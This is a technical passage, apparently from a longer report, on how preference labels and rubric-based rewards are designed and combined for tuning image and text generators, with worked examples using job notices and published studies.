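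HPSv2.1 received the prompt as well as the picture, so it had the information to penalise an attractive face that didn't match the request. But its score for PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as they stopped matching the prompt. This is the clearest case in the study of appeal overriding an instruction, although it comes from searching for high scores, not from tuning. As with best-of-n selection, a stronger search makes a flaw in the reward more likely to affect the result.

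Preference labels don't account for every young or pretty face that an image generator produces. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that people judged 74 percent of generated images to show someone in a younger age group. One of the two generators was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Mannering and colleagues list among models without preference tuning. An auditor who examined only the finished generator would wrongly attribute to tuning any biases that were present before it.

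### Correcting the score afterwards

Mannering and colleagues propose removing the bias from a trained reward model's output. For each image, they estimate attractiveness A and replace the score S with

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to make this quantity as small as possible:

(change in the score)² + λ × (mutual information between A and the adjusted score)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, and is zero when they are unrelated. The first term keeps the new score close to the old one, and λ sets the weight on removing the link with attractiveness. If attractive faces score higher on average, β₀ is negative and reduces that advantage.

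They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all pairings of the four reward models and five generators, correlations fell from between 0.07 and 0.35 to between −0.01 and 0.11. The original correlations are lower than in the editing experiment, probably because these pictures differ in many other ways and came with detailed prompts. At a correlation of 0.33, attractiveness accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in scores, so the correction can remove most of the correlation while barely changing the rest of the score.

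The correction is easy to apply, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the unattractive face. Mannering and colleagues want scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, and they tested the correction on prompts that don't mention looks. For "an unattractive face", the score should go down as the face becomes more attractive, so a score that ignores attractiveness is still wrong. One fixed β₀ can't make the score ignore attractiveness for some prompts and fall with it for others. A developer would need to detect which prompts mention looks and handle them separately, or collect a separate judgement of whether each image fits its prompt. The correction also takes on any biases in the model that estimates attractiveness.

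### When tuning improves prompt fidelity

Preference tuning has also made image generators follow prompts better. Diffusion-DPO, an early adaptation of direct preference optimization to image generators, used Pick-a-Pic's choices to tune SDXL. Human evaluators found improvements in both visual appeal and prompt fidelity. This fits the calculation for text, where a reward that favors appeal harms instruction following only if the two conflict strongly enough. When a generator often leaves out or garbles objects, an image that gets them right tends to look better too.

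More recent work shows how the choice of reward affects how closely images follow prompts. *POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) left the generator unchanged and tuned a language model to rewrite users' short prompts before they reached the generator. A judge model compared the images on three criteria, one for quality and two for how well they matched the original prompt. The rewritten prompts raised the generator FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.70 to 0.79 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

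Chen and colleagues also trained a version with aesthetics as a fourth criterion. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate on aesthetics against users' original prompts was 0.818. The version without that criterion had the highest win rate on matching the prompt, although Chen and colleagues call the aesthetics version competitive there too. Adding a reward for appeal seems to have reduced prompt fidelity somewhat, even on ordinary requests and with two of the four criteria still rewarding fidelity. A rewriter that adds attractive details probably has more ways to depart from the user's request than one that only clarifies it.

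Reward models can also undervalue appeal. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* reports that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to images with rich detail and high aesthetic value, even though people like them. This can be consistent with the results on conflict prompts, because a model that matches pictures to text may mark down details that a short caption doesn't mention and still score a clean picture higher than a deliberately bad one. Making the score depend less on appeal would reduce the bias toward clean pictures but worsen the undervaluing of detailed ones.

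### Prompts for an audit

A developer can look for these problems before tuning by repeating Guo and colleagues' test on the reward model. The developer can score each pair of images twice, once against the ordinary caption and once against the rewritten prompt. A reward model that always scores the polished picture higher will be right the first time and wrong the second, so its accuracy will be 50 percent. A model that accounts for the prompt should score the other picture higher the second time.

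The tuned and untuned versions of the generator should start from the same random noise, as in some of Mannering and colleagues' comparisons. The prompts should include plain requests, requests for something unattractive, and requests that don't specify appearance.

| Prompt | Change after tuning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Three dogs on a beach | More pictures with two dogs | The generator follows ordinary instructions less well |
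| Three dogs on a beach, blurred and badly lit | Three dogs, sharp and sunny | Appeal overrides an explicit request |
| A person on a beach | Younger, more attractive people | The default has changed, but no instruction has failed |

As with text, the judge should not be the reward model used for tuning. A program that detects objects can count the dogs. BLIP and the language-model judge disagreed on Playground, so checking blur and lighting probably requires at least two judges, with people reviewing the cases where they differ. The reviewers should answer a narrow question, such as whether the picture is blurred.

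## Labelling attributes separately

In multi-objective labelling, a developer asks raters narrow questions, such as whether a picture is blurred, across a whole dataset instead of asking only a few reviewers. The raters give a separate answer for each attribute. For the two notices, these answers could show whether a rater who preferred B knew that the closing date was missing.

### Four kinds of label

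**Graded scores.** In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the same attributes used in *HelpSteer* (2023). The correctness score also covers completeness, and raters tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing key information. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating.

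*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MHP, a dataset built from 918,315 pairs of images. Raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality. The researchers then converted each rater's scores into a preference or a tie on each attribute, which discards how large the difference was and whether either image was good. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes labels for text that keep more of this information. Raters could answer "both are good" or "both are bad" on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and they also explained their choices in writing.

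**Checklists.** *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) split the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions, and the judgement of a video into 64. To write the image questions, the researchers made a scale for each of 18 attributes and turned its steps into questions. Raters gave consistent answers about 89 percent of the time, but many of the questions had one common answer, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and the researchers had to rebalance them for training. If 90 percent of the answers to a question are yes, two people who answer at random in that proportion will agree 82 percent of the time.

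To build the RichHF-18K dataset, Liang, He and colleagues asked raters to click on the parts of an image that looked wrong or didn't match the prompt (*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2023). Raters then clicked on the prompt words that the image had got wrong, and scored the image for plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

A careful rater might label the two notices like this:

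| Design | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | Correctness 4, helpfulness 4 | Correctness 2, helpfulness 2, "key information is missing" ticked |
| Verdicts on the pair | Better on relevance | Better on naturalness |
| Checklist | Gives the date: yes. Makes you want to apply: no | Gives the date: no. Makes you want to apply: yes |
| Marks | None | "Closing date" marked in the request |

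All four designs record the missing date, but they treat B's charm differently. HelpSteer2 has no scale for warmth, so warmth can only affect the helpfulness score. Naturalness, which Mikhailov and colleagues define as being more human-like, is a rough substitute for warmth. The checklist captures charm only because its author included a question about it.

An overall score can also reflect whether a response followed certain instructions. In one example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer. The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. A full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness, presumably because it ignores the requested format. An analyst who used the correctness score to measure instruction following would miss this difference.

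Omissions are hard to mark on an image because a missing object has no location. If an image lacks an object the prompt asks for, raters following RichHF-18K's guidelines click only on the word in the prompt. Liang and colleagues say the right way to label such cases is somewhat ambiguous.

The wording of a fault also matters when a prompt asks for something unattractive. The same guidelines allow distorted bodies and objects if the prompt specifies them, but make no such exception for excessive blur. A rater who followed them literally would mark a blurred photograph as faulty even if the user had asked for blur. Separate labels therefore need at least one question that refers to the request.

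### How far ten designers agreed

Separate labels are of little use if people can't agree on them. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with ten professional designers, who compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite). Five judged images made from a description of the style, and the other five judged images made from a literal description of the layout and contents. Each group gave an overall preference and judged several narrower criteria, for a total of nine.

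The designers judged images for 80 prompts on each criterion. For each prompt, they read the text, then saw two images at a time and chose left or right, with no ties allowed. Zhu and colleagues turned each designer's choices into a ranking of the four images and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. The last column below converts tau into the chance that two designers order a pair of images the same way.

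| Criterion | Group | Kendall's tau | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typography: is the requested text right? | Description | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Description | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 57% |
| Color accuracy | Description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 56% |
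| Typography: is it well crafted? | Style | 0.119 | 56% |
| Color harmony | Style | 0.103 | 55% |

Agreement was low, though clearly better than chance on every criterion. Zhu and colleagues applied the same measure to other datasets and got 0.144 for people ranking sushi, 0.216 for films, and 0.302 for a set of mostly photo-style AI images. Their figures put mood and overall preference slightly above sushi, although they write that all the style criteria fall below it.

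Designers generally agreed more on criteria they could check against the request, except for color accuracy, which drew about as much agreement as mood. With 80 prompts, each value of tau has a standard error of at least 0.017, so the gap between requested typography and color harmony is probably real, but many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Designers agreed on overall preference at least as much as on each of the four narrower style criteria, so splitting the style judgement into parts did not increase agreement.

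The lack of a tie option may have lowered agreement on the checkable criteria. If all four posters spell the requested text correctly, a designer still has to rank them on text accuracy. The ranking will be arbitrary or will reflect which poster looks better, even though the label was supposed to exclude appeal. A yes-or-no question about each poster would avoid this.

However, narrow questions about single images also produced disagreement. When judging overall preference, the designers also rated each image's hallucination, meaning content the prompt had not called for, as "no", "minor" or "major". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.141 in the style group and 0.165 in the description group, slightly below the figure of about 0.19 for the same designers' rankings. Most disagreements were between "no" and "minor". One designer called 3 percent of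 images major hallucinations and another called 26 percent, so they seem to have used different thresholds. The rating would also miss the fault in notice B, which leaves something out but adds nothing unrelated to the request.

Better guidelines can help with thresholds. In HelpSteer2, agreement on correctness rose from 0.472 to 0.715 (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) after the researchers clarified difficult cases, kept the three most consistent raters for each answer and removed unreliable raters. Some of the increase comes from selecting raters who agree rather than from better judgement.

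TASTE cannot show how designers trade one attribute for another, such as how much color accuracy they would give up for a more harmonious poster. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so nobody judged the same image for both color accuracy and color harmony. Using separate prompts does prevent an answer on one criterion from influencing the answer on another.

Separate criteria reveal differences in existing scorers' performance that an overall label would hide. Zhu and colleagues compared nine scorers with the designers' majority verdicts, and none agreed on more than 54.3 percent of pairs, averaged over all criteria. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which rates a picture's beauty without seeing the prompt, agreed on 55 percent of pairs for visual hierarchy but only 41 percent for requested typography. PickScore agreed on 58 percent for mood and 45 percent for spatial accuracy. It received only the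 design's purpose, so it could not check the image against the layout description, but that alone should have put its spatial accuracy figure near 50 percent. The images these scorers favored were apparently somewhat more likely to get the request wrong. Because there were only four generators, this could be due to one that makes attractive images but handles text and layout badly.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the labels, which matched the majority on 61.1 percent of pairs. They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1 percent for a single designer, but that figure includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Five designers choosing at random would reach 69 percent by the same formula. Their breakdown of the votes allows a fairer comparison. All five designers agreed on 17.3 percent of pairs, 36.1 percent split four to one, and 46.6 percent split three to two. Comparing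 each designer with the other four, and giving half credit when those four are tied, yields

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

So the model may already predict the panel about as well as another designer would. More labels per image would improve the target more than a better model would.

Zhu and colleagues work for Lica World, which publishes data for AI graphic design, and Contra, a professional network that recruited the designers. Both companies stand to gain if developers decide they need expert labels on separate criteria. The low agreement figures are easier to believe because they don't serve that interest.

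### Whether separate questions get separate answers

Raters who score several attributes may still be recording a single impression, as the dominant factor in the HUMAINE ratings suggests. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943. This is partly because both are defined to include whether the answer did what the prompt requested, but the reported agreement between raters allows a stricter test of whether the two labels reflect one impression.

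In the final dataset, agreement on each of these scales was about 0.79, with three raters per answer. If we treat agreement as a measure of reliability, the average of three raters has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If raters' errors on one scale were unrelated to their errors on the other, the two averages could not correlate above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The reported correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that raters made the same errors on both scales. The margin is small and the calculation is approximate. If the correlation comes from individual scores instead of averages, the limit would be 0.79 and the evidence would be much stronger.

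Shared errors can arise without a halo effect. A rater who misses a false statement will score the answer too high on both correctness and helpfulness, even if its appeal didn't influence them. Either way, the correctness score is not an independent check on the helpfulness score.

HelpSteer2's other scales, verbosity and complexity, correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06 and 0.18. A 4 for verbosity means only that an answer is long, so a rater who likes the answer has no reason to raise or lower the score. Descriptive questions, such as "What closing date does the notice give?", may therefore be less open to a halo effect than evaluative ones, such as "How complete is the notice?".

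MHP gives better evidence that people can judge attributes separately. CLIP, which matches images to text, predicted the verdicts on fit to the prompt with 82.7 percent accuracy, but the overall verdicts on the same pairs with only 63.7 percent, so the two sets of verdicts must have differed on at least 19 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to judge each attribute separately, and it predicted the verdicts on detail with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for a single-score model trained on MHP. Raters must have judged detail consistently for a model to predict their verdicts that well, so the differences weren't just noise.

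Some questions add little because nearly every output gets the same answer. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4. In the ELOQUENT data, a system built on a one-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 94 percent of the safety labels but only 39 percent of the overall ones. Since there were four possible answers, most pairs probably received the same safety label. A designer can find such questions in a small pilot and drop them, unless the rare failures are serious.

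### Ways to limit the halo effect

Mikhailov and colleagues told raters to judge each criterion without considering their answers to the others. They don't report whether the instruction worked, and the experiments on warnings described earlier give little reason to rely on it.

Using different raters for each attribute stops one answer from influencing the next, but the notice's charm can still influence each rater. The error checkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues showed a halo effect even though a separate group gave the overall ratings. Hiding whatever might distract the rater would help more. For the notices, a program could extract every date and show the rater only the dates and the request.

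Another approach is to have raters mark faults before they give scores. RichHF-18K's interface uses this order so that the scores will be based on the faults raters have found. *ImageDoctor* (2025) presents a later model, tested on the same dataset, that also locates flaws first. But Liang and colleagues did not test what happens when raters score first, so they provide no estimate of the benefit. Marking also introduces its own bias, since their raters marked faces and hands more often than necessary.

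A developer could measure the halo effect directly by planting errors. The developer writes plain and charming versions of the notice, each with and without the date, and keeps all four the same length. Different raters see each version and say whether it gives the date. Suppose 5 percent wrongly say yes for the plain undated notice and 20 percent for the charming undated one. Carelessness alone would affect both about equally, so the 15-point difference is the effect of charm. The published accounts of these datasets don't seem to include such a test, although it would need only a few hundred judgements.

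An easier check would be to compare one HelpSteer2 rater's helpfulness score with another rater's correctness score for the same answer. If the correlation is much lower than when both scores come from the same rater, raters are carrying an impression or an error from one scale to the other.

### The case for one overall label

The overall label is still worth keeping when attributes are labelled separately. HelpSteer2, MHP, RichHF-18K, ELOQUENT and TASTE all collect both kinds of judgement. Xu and colleagues used 44,000 overall preferences between images to decide how much each question on their checklist should count.

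An overall preference is quick to collect, at least when the outputs are short. A rater reads two notices and clicks once, while a checklist with 61 questions needs 61 answers. For long outputs, reading takes most of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected overall preferences between pairs of long research reports for more than 5,000 queries. They expected each expert to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, and at least three experts judged each one. Once an expert has spent that long reading, answering a few more questions adds little time.

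| Dataset | What one rater did | Reported time or pay |
|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | Marked faults and words, gave four scores | About 3,000 hours in total, or 3.3 minutes per image |
| TASTE | Ranked four images on one criterion | About $90 an hour, 13 or 16 hours per designer |
| ELOQUENT | Gave five verdicts on a pair, with explanations | About $15 an hour |
| Lv and colleagues | Gave one overall verdict on two long reports, with a reason | 10 to 15 minutes |

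TASTE's figures imply a total of about $13,000 for 3,600 rankings, or $3.60 each. Discarded labels raise the cost further, and HelpSteer2 excluded about half of its annotations. *HelpSteer* notes that the work of rating answers grows in proportion to the number of answers per prompt, while the work of comparing them grows with the square of that number. For each attribute, four answers need four ratings or six comparisons, and ten answers need ten ratings or 45 comparisons.

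An overall label can also capture trade-offs that nobody has written down. Lv and colleagues asked their experts to consider alignment with the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence, but did not say how to weight them, so that the labels would show how people balance these qualities for different queries. They later used the labels to train a model that writes criteria for each new query.

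Their guidelines partly undermine this aim. When the four qualities conflict, experts must use a fixed order as a tie-breaker, with alignment first and coherence last. A trade-off would appear in exactly these cases, so some of the labels may reflect the guidelines rather than the experts' own priorities. The order is close to the lexicographic rule, and a developer who wants instructions to come first might reasonably impose it, but the resulting labels can't then be evidence that people naturally put instructions first.

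The last argument is that every list leaves something out. TASTE's designers also care about accessibility, consistency with a brand and suitability for the audience, which are not among the nine criteria. A rater giving an overall verdict can take them into account even if no one thought of them in advance.

Some lists miss more than others. On HPDv2, a test set of image preferences, a weighted sum of Xu and colleagues' yes-or-no answers predicted people's choices with 81.7 percent accuracy, compared with 83.3 percent for HPSv2, a reward model trained on overall preferences. Both were fitted partly to preferences from that dataset. A long checklist therefore lost little accuracy on ordinary images. It could lose more on unusual requests, where something not on the list is more likely to matter.

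### Choosing labels for a purpose

The best design depends on what the developer wants to learn.

| Purpose | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| Check whether an output meets stated requirements | A yes-or-no answer for each requirement, with evidence, on one output at a time |
| Find out which compliant output people find more appealing | A comparison on appeal alone, with ties allowed |
| Follow an attribute across versions of a model | Graded scores, with examples for each point on the scale |
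| Repair an output | Marks on the fault |
| Judge work whose qualities are hard to list | An overall verdict, with a short reason |
| Learn how people trade compliance for appeal | An overall verdict and a check of each requirement, from the same person |

Marks are useful for repair because they show where a fix is needed. Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the faulty areas of an image, then had a generator repaint only those areas. Their model was much less reliable at finding the words in a prompt that the image failed to depict correctly, identifying only about a third of those that raters had marked. It is therefore more useful for fixing a distorted hand than for detecting that a requested object is missing.

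The combination in the last row would show whether the 73 raters out of 100 who chose notice B missed the absence of the closing date or accepted it. After choosing, each rater answers whether B gave the date. Suppose 60 of the 73 say yes. They were wrong, so their choices are no evidence that they would accept a notice without the date. At most 13 raters knowingly preferred the charming notice without it. If 60 had said no, the developer would have good evidence that raters were willing to give up the date for charm.

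The developer should hide the notices before asking this question. Otherwise raters will look back at them, and someone who had overlooked the omission will answer correctly and seem to have accepted it. The developer can then show the notices again, point out the missing date and let raters change their choice. The original choices show what people prefer when they read normally, and the revised ones show what they prefer once they know the date is missing. If many people switch to A, training on the original labels would reward the model for omissions that raters don't notice.

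## Combining separate labels into a training signal

Suppose raters have labelled notices separately for each requirement and for appeal. To tune a model on these labels, a developer still has to choose a formula that combines them, and that formula sets how much appeal makes up for a missing date. Raters who give holistic labels make that tradeoff themselves without explaining it, whereas other people can check the developer's formula.

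### Three formulas applied to four notices

This example uses notices A and B again and adds two more, F and G. Notice F is curt but meets all three requirements. Notice G is a pleasure to read and gives the date, but it uses bold headings and is 90 words long.

A **weighted sum** is the simplest formula. With the weights from the first section, it is

reward = 3 × requirements met + appeal

A **gate** gives the same reward to notices that meet every requirement and zero to all others, so appeal counts only once the requirements are met.

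With a **constraint**, the developer sets a limit on failures across everything the model writes, and training maximises average appeal within that limit. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.2 missed requirements per notice. Training enforces it with a penalty:

reward = appeal − λ × requirements missed

The penalty λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and training adjusts it as it goes:

new λ = λ + step size × (average missed − 0.2)

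If λ starts at 3, the model writes only notices like B. With a step size of 0.5, λ rises to 3.4, 3.8 and 4.2. Once λ is above 4, A scores higher than B. The model switches to A and misses nothing, so λ drifts down again. λ settles around 4, where A and B tie. The best the model can do within the limit is to write A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, for an average appeal of 5.8.

| Notice | Requirements met | Appeal | Weighted sum | Gate | Constraint, λ = 4 |
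|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted sum favors B, the gate favors A, and the constraint leads to a mixture of the two. The weighted sum also ranks G, which breaks two requirements, above F, which breaks none.

A constraint amounts to a weighted sum whose relative weights change during training until the failure rate is acceptable. Developers may prefer setting a limit to setting weights, because "one notice in five may lack the date" is easier to discuss than "the date is worth four points of appeal". But the limit applies only on average, so a model could satisfy it by following every instruction on easy requests and ignoring many on hard ones.

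### Rules that don't produce a single score

**Ordered objectives** apply the lexicographic rule with a tolerance for small differences:

highest appeal among notices with requirements met ≥ best available − ε

If the tolerance ε is 0, this selects A. If ε is 1, B is close enough to A on requirements that appeal decides, and B wins. Hüyük and colleagues treat constraints as a special case of ordered objectives, in which the secondary goal matters only when all the constraints are satisfied. An order is also better than a gate at ranking responses that fail the gate. If the model has written only B and G, the gate scores both zero, but the order puts B first.

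**Pareto selection** doesn't need an exchange rate between attributes. One notice dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A dominates F because both meet three requirements and A is more appealing. Nothing dominates A, B or G, so these three form the Pareto front. The developer can discard F but has no reason to prefer A to G.

Adding attributes makes this worse. If ten attributes vary independently and without ties, the chance that one of two notices is better on all ten is 1 in 512, so nearly every notice ends up on the front.

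A **conditioned generator** postpones the choice until someone uses the model. For each pair, the developer records a code γ that shows which output won on each attribute. For A against B, the code is +1 for requirements and −1 for appeal. The reward depends on the code as well as the output:

r(output, γ) = τ × log(new probability given γ / old probability)

The developer puts the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in DPO. Training then makes A more likely under the code (+1, −1) and B more likely under (−1, +1). Users can request (+1, +1), but if the model can't write a notice that is both compliant and charming, the result will still fall short on at least one of the two.

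### When no answer passes the gate

Many developers now tune with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

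When a request has many requirements, often none of the model's answers meets them all. Suppose a model meets each requirement 80 percent of the time, independently, and writes eight answers per request. With ten requirements, there is a 40 percent chance that no answer meets them all. With twenty, the chance is 91 percent.

The usual remedy is to give partial credit. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 requirements each, and rewards an answer for the fraction it meets. For the notices, the developer could give 3 points for each requirement met and add the appeal score only when all three are met. B then gets 6 points for meeting two requirements and G gets 3 for meeting one, so the model can learn from a group that contains only incomplete notices like these.

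Partial credit also reduces the penalty for failing an instruction. In the earlier comparison, one model always writes notices like A, and the other reaches an appeal of 9 but sometimes omits the date. When the second model includes the date, its reward is 18 under either formula. When it omits the date, its reward is 0 under the strict gate and 6 with partial credit. The second model earns a higher average reward than the first if it omits the date less than 22 percent of the time under the strict gate, or less than 33 percent with partial credit. With the plain weighted sum, it earns more even if it always omits the date.

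With partial credit, meeting one requirement can also make up for missing another, so a notice without a date scores the same as a dated one that is slightly too long. *V-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by giving weighted credit for most criteria but cancelling it if the answer has any listed serious failure. If the developer lists "omits the closing date" as a serious failure and counts appeal in the weighted credit, B gets nothing and G keeps its 13 points.

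Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also use a gate with some tolerance. They separate essential criteria from additional ones, because in a plain weighted sum an answer could make up for failing an essential criterion by doing well on the additional ones. An answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, but one partly met criterion is allowed. A notice that gives the month of the deadline but not the day might therefore pass. With half credit for the date and an appeal of 9, it would score 16.5 and beat A.

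Yu and colleagues tuned a model that answers questions about images, and its average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. They changed the criteria, the grading and the formula together, so the results don't show whether the gate caused the gains.

### Training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares separate criteria with holistic preferences. Small models wrote answers of varying quality to 130,000 requests from real users. A larger model then listed the ways an answer to each request could fail, as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance score from 0 to 100.

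The model they wanted to improve, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored each answer on every checklist question. When a program could check a requirement, they averaged its result into the score. They then took a weighted average of each answer's scores, kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and tuned the model on those pairs with DPO. They also tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs chosen by two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the larger model without a checklist.

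| Source of preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 72.5 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Larger model, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Larger model with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval and FollowBench test whether answers meet every constraint, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rely on a judge's preferences. Skywork produced the biggest gain on AlpacaEval and the biggest losses on the two constraint tests. The checklist raised the FollowBench score by about 4 points and left the strict IFEval score reported here unchanged. Using the larger model as a judge without the checklist gave worse results on all four tests, so the benefit didn't come just from a stronger judge.

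FollowBench also includes content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Of the constraints in the study, these are the most similar to the missing closing date. The model satisfied 60.0 percent of them before tuning, 66.4 percent after tuning with the checklist, and 52.8 percent after tuning with Skywork.

The study's title is too strong for a developer who mainly wants answers that people like. Skywork beat the checklist on AlpacaEval by 8.6 points, and by 4.4 points after a correction for length. The checklist scores also predicted preferences less well on a standard test of reward models.

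The way the researchers wrote the checklists also affected the results. Training with checklists based on the request alone led to a FollowBench score of 72.8, compared with 75.3 for checklists based on ways that answers could fail. In early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a question to every checklist about whether the answer addressed the request directly and suited its context.

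### Weights, strict rewards and partial credit

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested two ways to turn one into a reward. The explicit version is a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ (weight × criterion met) / Σ weight

One scheme assigns a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall. Two important criteria therefore outweigh one essential criterion, and so do four optional ones. For example, a notice that omits an essential date can make up for it with four optional touches.

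In the implicit version, a language model reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 31 percent over a judge without a rubric. But the judge still makes a holistic decision, so how it trades one criterion against another is hidden again. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers.

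The results also suggest that criteria should be specific to each request. A fixed list, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, human-written rubrics and rubrics that a model wrote from good reference answers led to similar scores, 34.8 and 35.9 percent. Rubrics that the model wrote without reference answers led to a score of 32.0 percent.

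He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared strict rewards with partial credit in *AdvancedIF*. They tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with three alternative rewards: 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the fraction of criteria met, and the average of the two. Their benchmark covers complex single requests, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in the system prompt, which a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. The score is the percentage of answers that meet every criterion.

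| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

He and colleagues conclude that the strict reward is best, but the evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. The fractional reward scored 8 points higher on earlier instructions, which make up the largest part of the benchmark. If every prompt counts equally, the strict reward's overall lead shrinks from 4.5 points to about 2. The last row also seems to contain an error, because its three scores average 52.8, not 55.7. With the lower average, the mixed reward would come last, not second.

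The strict reward probably worked because the model could already meet every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts. If the training prompts were similar, most groups of answers would include some successes. The fractional reward should work better, at least at first, on requests that a model almost never fully satisfies. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) criticizes both training rewards, arguing that one score for a whole response is too sparse and ambiguous. Its title suggests rewarding individual tokens instead.

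### Why changing the weights may not change the priority

A developer who wants to give the requirements more weight could increase their coefficients. The effect depends on how the training algorithm rescales the rewards and on which attribute is easier to improve.

GRPO usually adds up the rewards before calculating advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, where one answer earns neither reward. Whether the other earns one or both, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, so training treats full and partial success alike. GDPO instead calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them. When the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41. It then rescales the totals across many requests.

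*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when developers add several rewards together before computing the update, the update depends only on their total, not on how much each one contributed.

Separate scaling helped when Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, it raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and the rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent.

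Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes the weight of a requirement relative to appeal depend on the group of notices. Among A, B, F and G, the standard deviation is 0.96 for requirements and 3.70 for appeal, so with equal weights one requirement is worth 3.9 points of appeal. If three of four notices met every requirement and the fourth missed one, the standard deviation for requirements would be 0.5. With appeal unchanged, a requirement would then be worth 7.4 points. The penalty for a missing date therefore grows as omissions become rarer, even though the developer never changed the weights.

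Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights on rewards changes what a model prioritizes. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The model learned to keep to the limit in about 100 training steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

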